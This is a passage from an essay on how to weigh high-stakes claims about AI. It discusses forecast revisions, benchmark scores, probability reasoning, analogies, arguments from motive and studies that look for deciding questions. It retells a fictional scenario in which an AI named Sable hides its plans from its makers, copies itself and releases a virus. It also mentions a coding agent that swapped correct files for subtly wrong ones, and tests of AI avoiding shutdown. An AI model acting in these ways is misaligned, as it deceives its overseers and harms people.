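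Eli Lifland, the co-author responsible for much of the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In December 2025 he and his co-authors published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the original, mainly because they expected AI to help researchers less before then. In April 2026, after measurements showed the length of tasks AI could complete growing faster, they moved their dates earlier again. They explained both changes, as an honest update requires.

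They also graded their predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised. For example, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified in the summer of 2025 were about 75%, compared with the predicted 85%. If the 65% pace had continued, the expert programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive in March 2028, 35 months after publication instead of 23. Superintelligence would move from December 2027 to about May 2029.

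The authors graded their own predictions. They chose which ones to count and how to average them, and they judged the vaguer ones, such as how useful an assistant had become. Outsiders can easily recheck a test score, and it would be worth having someone independent grade the rest. Accurate predictions for 2025 would still be little evidence about how the scenario ends, since a forecaster who expected no disaster could have predicted much the same for that year.

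### When machines pass the sceptics' tests

AI researchers have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop thinking it requires intelligence. They call this the AI effect. A sceptic who argues this way can never be proved wrong, because they can take each new success as proof that the task was easier than it looked.

Sometimes, though, the task really was easier than it looked. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that a program able to do so would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By then Hofstadter had concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed. This was an honest update, because he had made a definite guess and admitted that the evidence contradicted it. Sceptics who now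 say that mathematics or programming requires less thought than they had believed should explain how machines do it without intelligence, and name a task that would change their minds.

It is harder to judge whether people have moved the standard in the case of ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-3, the player enters a simple game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the highest score among the leading models was 0.37%, or 0.50% in the revised results. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

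On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

The 99.9% score that Newport's reader relied on isn't a like-for-like comparison, but it is a better guide than the 62.7% score to what Astra can do with software designed for it, which is how many customers would use it. Both scores are legitimate, but people should decide which question they are asking before they see the results. Otherwise proponents and sceptics will each pick the score that suits them.

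OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet wrote in 2024 that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Solving one set of puzzles doesn't meet that standard, and because he set it beforehand, the foundation's position isn't an example of the AI effect, though it may look like one. His standard would be easier to test if he also said how long people should search for such tasks without success before concluding that there are none. A sceptic who offered ARC-AGI-3 itself as proof that AI can't learn unfamiliar rules should now give up that claim or explain what the test failed to measure.

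The change was just as fast in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When the first problems appeared in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%. After it also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, Epoch declared that the tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

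Those two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. The first score may be too low because the original test may have marked some correct answers wrong, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

In 2025, before Astra's success, the AI Now Institute dismissed FrontierMath as a measure of a narrow ability to answer clear questions with definite answers, and a poor guide to whether AI could cure cancer. The institute therefore wouldn't be shifting its standard by repeating the objection now. The objection is partly right, because research mathematicians often have to decide which questions are worth asking, and FrontierMath provides the questions. But the institute also claims that AI "cannot, in fact, create", and can only reflect, compress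 or remix what people have made. Unless it specifies what a machine would have to produce to count as creating, critics could describe any proof, design or discovery as a remix.

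## Stories, analogies and arguments about the speaker

Even when people agree on terms and dates, they can find a claim convincing for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI owned by a fictional company, Galvanic. Sable learns to hide its plans from its makers, copies itself onto other computers, and acquires money and human helpers. Later it releases a virus that causes cancers, and people give AI still more power because they need treatments.

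Readers who doubt that AI could kill everyone may doubt it less after reading a story that shows how. But as with Carlsmith's six steps, each added detail makes the story less likely. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

### When detail makes a story seem likelier

The question about Linda the bank teller comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which reports a series of similar experiments. In one simple version, 85% of 142 students thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

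Professionals gave similar answers. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, the two psychologists questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance of an event in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. The averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by large factors.

| Event in 1983 | Possible cause | Event alone | Event and cause |
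|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

An invasion followed by a suspension of relations cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason, yet the average estimate for the two events together was more than three times as high.

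Different people gave the two estimates, as with the two versions of the AI Impacts question, and we can't tell which group was further from the truth. Those who saw only the suspension may have underestimated its probability because they couldn't think of a cause. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible because they can't imagine one may be right to raise their estimate after reading about Sable. But they would be wrong to think Sable's story is more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, or to raise their estimate again for every new story with much the same plot.

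Other psychologists have found the Linda effect many times, but its size depends on the wording. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of students made the mistake when they estimated what percentage of men in a health survey fitted each of two descriptions, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each. Critics add that some people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That reading can't easily explain the forecasters' answers, because nobody in the first group saw the longer description.

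### What scenarios are good for

Writers who have to say what happens next often discover that they don't know. Readers of Sable's story can also ask whether Galvanic's engineers would notice the copying, or whether anyone could make such a virus without making laboratory staff suspicious. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that events will end the same way as the story, not that they will follow the same path. A biologist who showed that the virus wouldn't work would therefore rule out one route but barely weaken their thesis. For the same reason, the story can't add much support to the thesis, however realistic it seems.

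*AI 2027* is useful for more than its predicted dates, because its two endings branch from the same events and so draw attention to the decision that separates them. A government could use such scenarios without believing any of them, for example by collecting a dozen very different ones and looking for measures that would help in most, such as better security for the computers that store powerful models.

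### Strong feelings and untestable beliefs

People who think the public is too frightened of AI sometimes say that fear makes us ignore probability. The best-known evidence is *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

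| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The likelihood of the outcome greatly affected what people would pay to avoid losing money, but had little effect on what they would pay to avoid a shock. In another experiment, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% took the money, but when the chance of getting either was only 1%, 65% preferred the kiss.

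The second result did not replicate when Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments, gave the same choice to more than 7,000 people. It found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. The project didn't repeat the experiment with shocks, but other psychologists have suggested a different explanation for results of that kind. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but they have no obvious way to multiply a shock by 1%, whether or not the thought of it upsets them.

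So the evidence that fear makes people less sensitive to probability is weaker than its fame suggests. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that people worry too much. In the shock experiment, participants would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock, but only $10 to avoid a near-certain one. Someone who reacted to AI this way might do too much about a one-in-a-million risk and too little about a one-in-two risk.

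Other psychologists have studied why people like beliefs that evidence can't reach. In *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability* (2015), Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay report four experiments:

- Among 103 religious people, the most devout reported stronger beliefs after reading that science would never be able to test whether God exists than after reading that it might one day do so.
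- The researchers reminded about half of 179 Americans that data could show how well President Obama was doing. His supporters and opponents then disagreed less about his performance than those in the other half did.
- After 117 religious people read an article, the most devout were more likely to give untestable reasons for their faith if the article had criticised religion.
- Among 174 supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage, those who read facts that went against their view were more likely to say that the issue was a matter of moral opinion.

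These experiments used small samples, and nobody appears to have repeated them on the scale of Many Labs 2. They also concerned religion and politics, not forecasts of technology. If the results apply to AI, they apply to both proponents and sceptics. A proponent may start talking about motives nobody can observe after hearing that a model behaved well, and a sceptic who hears that a model solved a hard problem may start talking about "real" understanding.

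### The aeroplane, the asteroid and the car

Drawing on the AI Impacts survey, Harris and Raskin compared AI to an aeroplane that half of its engineers thought had at least a 10% chance of crashing. Nobody would board it, so the comparison shows clearly that 10% is a large risk. But a passenger who refuses to fly only misses a trip, whereas a patient who will probably die without an operation should accept a 10% chance of dying during it. Those who expect AI to cure most diseases think we are more like the patient. To choose between the two comparisons, we need to know what humanity would lose by waiting, which a figure for the risk doesn't include.

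Aircraft engineers also have records of past crashes and can test an aeroplane without passengers. Researchers can test today's AI, but they disagree about how much they can learn about superintelligence from those tests. In one respect the comparison understates the danger, because people can choose not to fly but couldn't avoid an AI that killed everyone.

The physicist Max Tegmark used a different comparison in Time magazine in April 2023. He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. We would expect governments to act at once. But astronomers can work out an asteroid's path and quickly correct their estimates of the risk. In February 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1%. Within about a week, new observations had brought it close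 to zero. Nobody has a comparable way of correcting estimates of the risk from AI.

Giving up advanced AI might also mean losing something we want, whereas destroying an asteroid would not. On the other hand, people build AI, unlike asteroids, and could in principle decide not to.

Sceptics' comparisons also depend on disputed assumptions. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) compares AI to the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose dangerous design led to better safety rules. The comparison works if AI's failures will be small enough to learn from. Proponents of existential risk deny this, arguing that nobody could recall a superintelligence after the first accident.

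The AI Now Institute compares the race to AGI with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Reagan-era programme that spent a billion dollars of public money on AI for military and commercial use and failed to meet its goals. The institute says that people relied on more computing power and data then, as they do now. But the comparison is a warning about today's AI only if more computing power and data will disappoint again, and so far they have produced far more than they did in the 1980s. As the technology analyst Benedict Evans says in *Ways to think about AGI*, past mistakes by AI scientists don't show that they are wrong now, but they are a reason to hesitate.

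### February 2020

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing tool, published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Fortune then printed a shorter version. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asks readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd, and says we are in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. He says he tells an AI what app he wants, leaves for four hours, and returns to find it finished and usually perfect. He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and other people who work at a screen to have the same experience within a few years. According to Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, the essay had over 55 million views in 24 hours.

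People who ignored an early warning about the pandemic have reason to be moved by the comparison with it. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2020) apologised to a friend who had written to him about the virus on 4 February 2020. He regretted that fear of ridicule can keep people from warning their friends when they see something growing exponentially. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, the writer Max Read partly attributes the comparison's appeal to short memories.

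We remember February 2020 because the alarm was justified. In 2005 the United Nations official in charge of the response to bird flu warned that a pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million people, but no such pandemic occurred in the following years. Most alarms seem overblown at first, whether they are true or false. If 90% of true alarms and 95% of false ones seem overblown at first, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so seeming overblown is no evidence for Shumer's warning.

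The technology show TBPN, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that the number of people who caught Covid followed a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. That is true, but a logistic curve looks like an exponential one at the start. The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every period.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of a million | Ceiling of a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
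| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |

After five periods, nobody could tell the three apart. Covid did level off, but by then it had infected a large part of humanity, so a ceiling is reassuring only if we know it is low. Epidemiologists could at least estimate Covid's ceiling, because a virus runs out of people to infect. Nobody has a similar way to calculate where AI progress will stop.

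Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argues that AI also differs from the virus because it reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing and liability rules, whereas the virus spread regardless of human institutions. Shumer partly agrees. He expects licences, legal responsibility and heavy regulation, among other things, to delay AI but not stop it. The two disagree about how long the delay will be, and comparing AI to a virus doesn't help to answer that.

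#### From programming to other work

Kahn disputes the essay's most important step, the inference from programming to other office work. He had predicted that AI would transform such work by 2029, so he isn't a sceptic about AI in general. But he points out that a program that is bad enough won't run, and that an AI can test its own code automatically and learn from the results. There is no such test for a lawyer's contract or a doctor's treatment plan.

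Kahn supports this with GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks on which the best models matched human experts. The experts who judged the work agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Kahn concludes that an automatic check of professional work might be wrong a third of the time. That goes too far, because when two experts disagree about which document is better, there may be no right answer, and the grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with one another. But he is right that companies will find it harder to train and trust AI where people disagree about what good work is.

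The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises another checkable objection in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. Shumer's original essay cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but left out that the headline figure is for tasks a model completes only half the time. Few employers would accept that failure rate. The objection is strong against Shumer's account of what AI could do in February, but weaker against the trend, because in May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling roughly every four months.

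Shumer also made a prediction that readers can test. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" for a task today, it will almost certainly do the task nearly perfectly in six months. Anyone who kept a list of such tasks in February could have tried them again in August.

Much of his advice doesn't depend on the comparison with Covid. He recommends practising with AI for an hour a day, building up savings and being careful about new debt. For many people, these steps would be worth taking even if he were wrong about their jobs.

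### "You just don't get it"

Shumer says the debate about whether AI is really improving is over. He writes that anyone who still doubts the improvement hasn't used the current models, has a reason to play them down, or is relying on experience from 2024. This list omits people who have used the latest models and found them unreliable. Marcus names one possible example, the journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI. She found the programming tool Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted the correct sound recordings from her app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

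Salvaggio met milder versions of this at conferences on AI risk. Committed believers made him feel that his doubts came from a lack of imagination, up-to-date knowledge or even empathy. He noticed that people who raised doubts in policy discussions first apologised and insisted they weren't sceptics. He also describes a speaker who said AI was disrupting the market less than expected, then answered questions as though it were causing immense upheaval.

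None of these supposed failings is evidence about whether AGI is coming. A person with little imagination can be right that a particular forecast lacks evidence, and being kind doesn't make anyone better at estimating when AGI will arrive. The charge about knowledge is different, because people in AI companies do see models before the public does. Outsiders can ask them what they have seen and when everyone else will be able to see it. An engineer who only says that outsiders wouldn't understand gives them nothing to check, but if the engineer says that an unreleased model can run a company's accounts unaided, an accountant can test that once the model is on sale.

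Salvaggio's own evidence has the same problem. He complains that people in the field prefer anecdotes to studies, but he bases his view of AI as fragile and "hopelessly stupid" on his work as an artist who looks for glitches. Someone who looks for failures will find them, just as someone who builds simple apps for a living will find successes. His policy advice is better supported because it doesn't rely on that work. He wants policymakers to work out which harms are most likely, since there is no limit to the harms people can imagine.

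### Marketers, believers and conspiracy theorists

Sceptics have unflattering explanations for belief in AGI too. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven argues that the idea has much in common with a conspiracy theory. He lists three things such a theory needs: a plan flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. He admits that the comparison is imperfect and says he isn't dismissing the real achievements of AI researchers.

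The first of these matters most, because it concerns how people treat evidence. Heaven quotes Jeremy Cohen, a scholar who studied a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others decided that every death was a suicide. Heaven sees something similar in the response to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025. Those enthusiasts predicted later dates for AGI instead of concluding that it was impossible, or at least that it was impossible with that kind of model.

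But moving a predicted date back is a reasonable response to one disappointing product, which does little to show that AGI can't be built. The enthusiasts changed their forecasts, whereas deaths did not make Cohen's immortals expect shorter lives. To show that believers in AGI reason as the immortals did, Heaven would need to find believers whose confidence and predicted dates stay the same whatever happens.

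The hope that AI will save us is even weaker evidence about whether the claims are true. People also hoped that vaccines would save them from smallpox, and they were right. Heaven says it is impossible to debunk an idea that keeps changing, but he also says that a machine smarter than people at everything is a dream "unmoored from reality". If nobody can debunk the idea, he needs another reason to be so sure that it is false. His reason is that intelligence isn't a quantity we can keep increasing, since clever people are often bad at the piano or at looking after children. But AI could transform society without being good at everything, as Karnofsky's definition allows.

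David Krueger, an AI researcher who believes that AGI may be about five years away, made the same charge against sceptics when Heaven put it to him. He thinks it is an article of faith to say AGI won't come, and that sceptics are denying the obvious. Neither man can show whether AGI is coming by calling the other a believer.

Other critics draw conclusions directly from the resemblance to religion. The writer Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds predictions of an AI apocalypse no different from ancient prophecies, and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. By the same reasoning, a government in 1960 could have ignored nuclear war, which also resembles prophecies of fire from heaven. The long record of failed prophecies justifies initial doubt, but it doesn't settle whether these warnings are right. Physicists could explain how a hydrogen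 bomb works, and people who warn about AI offer arguments and experiments that others can examine. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, says that the excitement about AGI makes him suspicious, which is a good reason to examine the claims closely but not a substitute for doing so.

#### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype surrounds a definite product that people can test, such as a new kind of insulin, and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype is long-lasting overpromising in which people predict that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now. He identifies nine uncertainties that keep it going. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for,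 when it will come and how it will make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, ethics and human survival.

He argues that venture capitalists profit from all this. They invest in companies that don't yet make money, and their investments gain value when other people become excited. A vague promise suits them better than an exact one, because many kinds of investor can see what they want in it, and the company can change its plans without seeming to fail.

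This is a plausible explanation of why investors fund vague promises, and it could be true even if AGI arrives next year. He also says that AGI isn't technically feasible, although he describes its feasibility as strongly controversial. His account of how uncertainty helps investors can't settle whether AGI is feasible.

His theory also fits opposite observations. In his account, the head of OpenAI asking for regulation is part of the hype, and so is other investors' refusal to accept any. Predictions of near dates create urgency, and predictions of distant ones let promoters avoid being held to account. Hopes and fears both attract attention. Popper made the same complaint about the theories of Freud and Adler. Belsunces Gonçalves could answer it by naming something a company might do that his theory rules out. For example, he might predict that companies will never accept a definition of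 AGI that outsiders can test, or never give up a profitable product because of a risk they have described.

### What a motive shows

People in AI companies do have reasons to exaggerate. A senior executive told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a high-paying trading firm. If it were any closer, the executive said, there would be little point. Hanna and Bender say companies use the term AGI to suggest awesome power, as they did with "AI" until overuse in marketing weakened the term.

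A speaker's motives matter when we have to take their word for something. Suppose a reader gives a claim about a new model a 30% chance of being true. A salesperson might make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from them should raise the reader's confidence only to 34%. An independent tester might make the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from them should raise the reader's confidence to 72%. Neither person's motives matter much if the reader can try the model.

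Shumer's essay contains both testimony and argument. Only he knows how well the AI did his work that Monday, so it is relevant that he sells AI products and, as Marcus points out, that he once made claims about his own model that others couldn't reproduce. These facts are a reason to discount his description of the AI's work as "usually perfect", but they have no bearing on his argument that lawyers' work resembles programming. Kahn examined that argument without considering who had made it.

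Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports another argument about the source. The editor Jeffrey Bilbro dismissed Shumer's essay as AI-generated "word salad" by someone with a vested interest. The columnist Megan McArdle replied that if AI had written something that caused such a stir, this supported Shumer's thesis. It would support only a small part of that thesis. An AI that can write a popular essay threatens some writers, but plenty of bad essays have been popular, and other work, such as accounting, isn't judged by its popularity.

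An explanation by motive also has to fit the people it is meant to explain. Money may explain why some companies promise AGI soon, but not why Yudkowsky and Soares want to close those companies, or why Jacob Coxon left his job at one of them. They may have other motives, such as a wish to feel important, but if critics can always find one, the explanation fits everybody. Salvaggio, who thinks the evidence for AGI is flimsy, rejects the idea that people who worry about AI risk are frauds. He found them sincere, friendly and professional. Sincere people can still be wrong, so their sincerity doesn't support their forecasts either.

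Sceptics have interests too. Hanna and Bender sell a book called *The AI Con*, and Marcus is well known for doubting today's AI. Readers should check their claims about AI as they would check a company's announcement.

#### Harmful beliefs

A related mistake is to reject a claim because of what happens when people believe it. Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can do complex work at record speed in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that borrows Shumer's title. They object mainly that he frightens people by opening with a pandemic, and that fear puts pressure on legislators to restrict AI. They prefer hopeful stories, such as one about a father who used Google's Gemini to learn about his son's illness and get him life-saving care. Like Shumer's account of his Monday, this is a single case that the writers chose because it suited their argument.

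The AI Now Institute argues that fear has the opposite effect, because warnings about existential risk make AI look all-powerful and so help the companies that sell it. Fear might have both effects, by encouraging investors and alarming voters. But whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on how the warnings affect share prices.

### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute makes a more serious charge about priorities, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because people describe it as so abstract and powerful that it comes before every other means and end. The institute says earlier technology enthusiasts at least had to explain how a device would solve a problem, whereas people now assert that AGI will change everything without explaining how.

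Its clearest example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By the institute's account, he dismissed the climate damage from AI's energy use, arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so. The institute replies that solving climate change also takes political will, cooperation between countries and help for people who lose their homes.

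That reply is a good objection, because people who can't cooperate well enough to use the solutions they already have may not cooperate to use new ones from an AGI. For Schmidt to be right, AGI would have to invent something so cheap that everyone adopted it out of self-interest, such as a new source of energy. This is possible, but he would have to argue for it.

He would also have to compare the right quantities. Let the expected damage from climate change be 100 units. Suppose that new data centres add 2 units, that they raise the chance of getting AGI in time by 5 percentage points, and that AGI would prevent 30 units of damage. On average the data centres then prevent

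0.05 × 30 = 1.5 units

which is less than they add. If AGI would prevent 60 units, they would prevent 3 on average and be worth building, at least on this measure. The result depends on how much the *new* data centres improve the chance of AGI. It isn't enough to show that AGI would be wonderful, or even that it is likely, because it might arrive just as soon without them.

The same check works on the moral version of the argument. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. Andreessen counts the deaths caused by delay but leaves out any that haste might cause. Someone could use the same one-sided count to end the discussion in the other direction, by considering only the deaths AI might cause and calling it murder to continue.

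The institute's charge is weaker when applied to how people argue in general. It names Schmidt, but its other examples are vaguer. One is a general feeling that the US government will have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. Another is the idea that science may not need public funding if AI makes the discoveries Amodei promises. The institute says this follows the same logic, but doesn't name anyone who has drawn that conclusion.

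Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show whether lawmakers, who have limited time and money, neglect one danger when they hear about another.

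One aim can sometimes outrank the rest. If a house is on fire, its owners are right to stop discussing the curtains, because they can see the fire, they know that water will help, and they lose nothing by leaving the curtains for an hour. Someone who wants to put AGI ahead of climate policy, public science or civil rights has to provide comparable grounds: evidence that AGI is near, a reason to think that the proposed measure would change the outcome, and an estimate of what people would lose while the other aims waited.

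## How to evaluate a high-stakes claim about AI

Readers can use six steps to test a claim that AI will soon cure every disease, or kill everyone, even though they can't check the outcome yet. The steps work just as well on a sceptic's claim that AI will change very little.

1. Restate the claim with defined terms and a date, then ask the speaker whether that is what they meant. Without a definition and a date, nobody can say later whether the claim came true. Without the speaker's agreement, a critic may refute something nobody said.
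2. Split the claim into premises. People who reject a conclusion often accept most of the reasons for it, so this shows them which ones to argue about.
3. Ask both sides what they would expect to see within a year or two if the claim were false, and what they would expect if it were true. If someone gives the same answer to both questions, they can't later cite those events as support.
4. Look for the observation on which the answers differ most. By the likelihood ratio, that observation will be the strongest evidence.
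5. Judge each proposed measure by its own cost, using the threshold formula. The same risk may justify one measure and not another.
6. Write down a probability and the reasons for it, and set a date for returning to it.

The last step is necessary because people misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of the visits were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

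### Splitting an argument into premises

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) carried out the second step on a large scale. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI and their premises from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where each pair conflicted. They call a conflict a root if it would remain even after the others were settled.

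| Type of premise | What it concerns | Share of premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| Causal | What leads to what | 29% | 40% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | What a word means | About 5% | About 4% |

Forecasts and causal claims made up two-fifths of the premises but two-thirds of the root conflicts. The speakers seldom disagreed about present facts or about whether extinction would be bad.

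One of the pairs is two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people can manage the dangers of AI by developing it gradually. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter does, and he says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, and a single fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

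Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AIs could make a serious failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is evidence about failures from which nobody recovers. LeCun's historical premise can therefore be true without settling the dispute, because Yampolskiy can accept the history and still question whether it applies.

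Three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Anyone who splits an argument has to supply such premises and should check them with the speaker, who may not accept them. Two people reviewed 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and had no reservations about 196. But podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and people's stated reasons may not be the ones that convinced them. The method also doesn't test whether the premises are true.

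The study found a different pattern in arguments about jobs, where nearly half of the root conflicts were over forecasts. In arguments about AI companions, speakers seemed to differ more over values and definitions, such as what counts as a genuine relationship, though there were too few of these arguments to be sure. Evidence can eventually settle a forecast, but it can't settle whether a friendship with a machine is real, however much data we collect on loneliness.

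### When the two sides looked for a deciding question

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find observations that would change people's minds. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

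They looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They counted a catastrophe as existential only if humanity went extinct or suffered a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
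| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The worried group's estimate moved by five percentage points, but the sceptics may not have caused the change. Of the six people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

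One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the worried group. Even so, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

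For at least half of each group, the institute found a question that was 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI had caused a catastrophe. In its example, a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result. That result would lower their estimate to 6.2%, while the opposite result would raise it to 29.7%. That is a large change for one person, but the questions that would move the worried group were mostly about whether researchers can make AI safe, while the sceptics would be moved more by questions about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power.

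AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, though often debated, was not a strong crux for either group. Someone who cites an economic boom or a disappointing year as evidence about extinction should therefore explain the connection.

The institute found that the participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. No event before 2030 was likely to refute either starting point.

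The project was small, its participants were chosen because they disagreed, and it took place before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers. Researchers elsewhere also change their minds less than one might hope. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported some change of belief, 24% none, and 41% said it was complicated.

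But one sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die the same way they would to a 25% chance. And a narrower claim than one about extinction may have cruxes that people can observe sooner.

### A worked example: AI that builds AI

Suppose a proponent says that AI now builds AI and that progress will soon run away. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic set out in June 2026. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI makes research far more efficient, but people keep directing it. In the third, AI improves itself without people. The proponent seems to mean the third, but "soon" and "run away" could mean many things.

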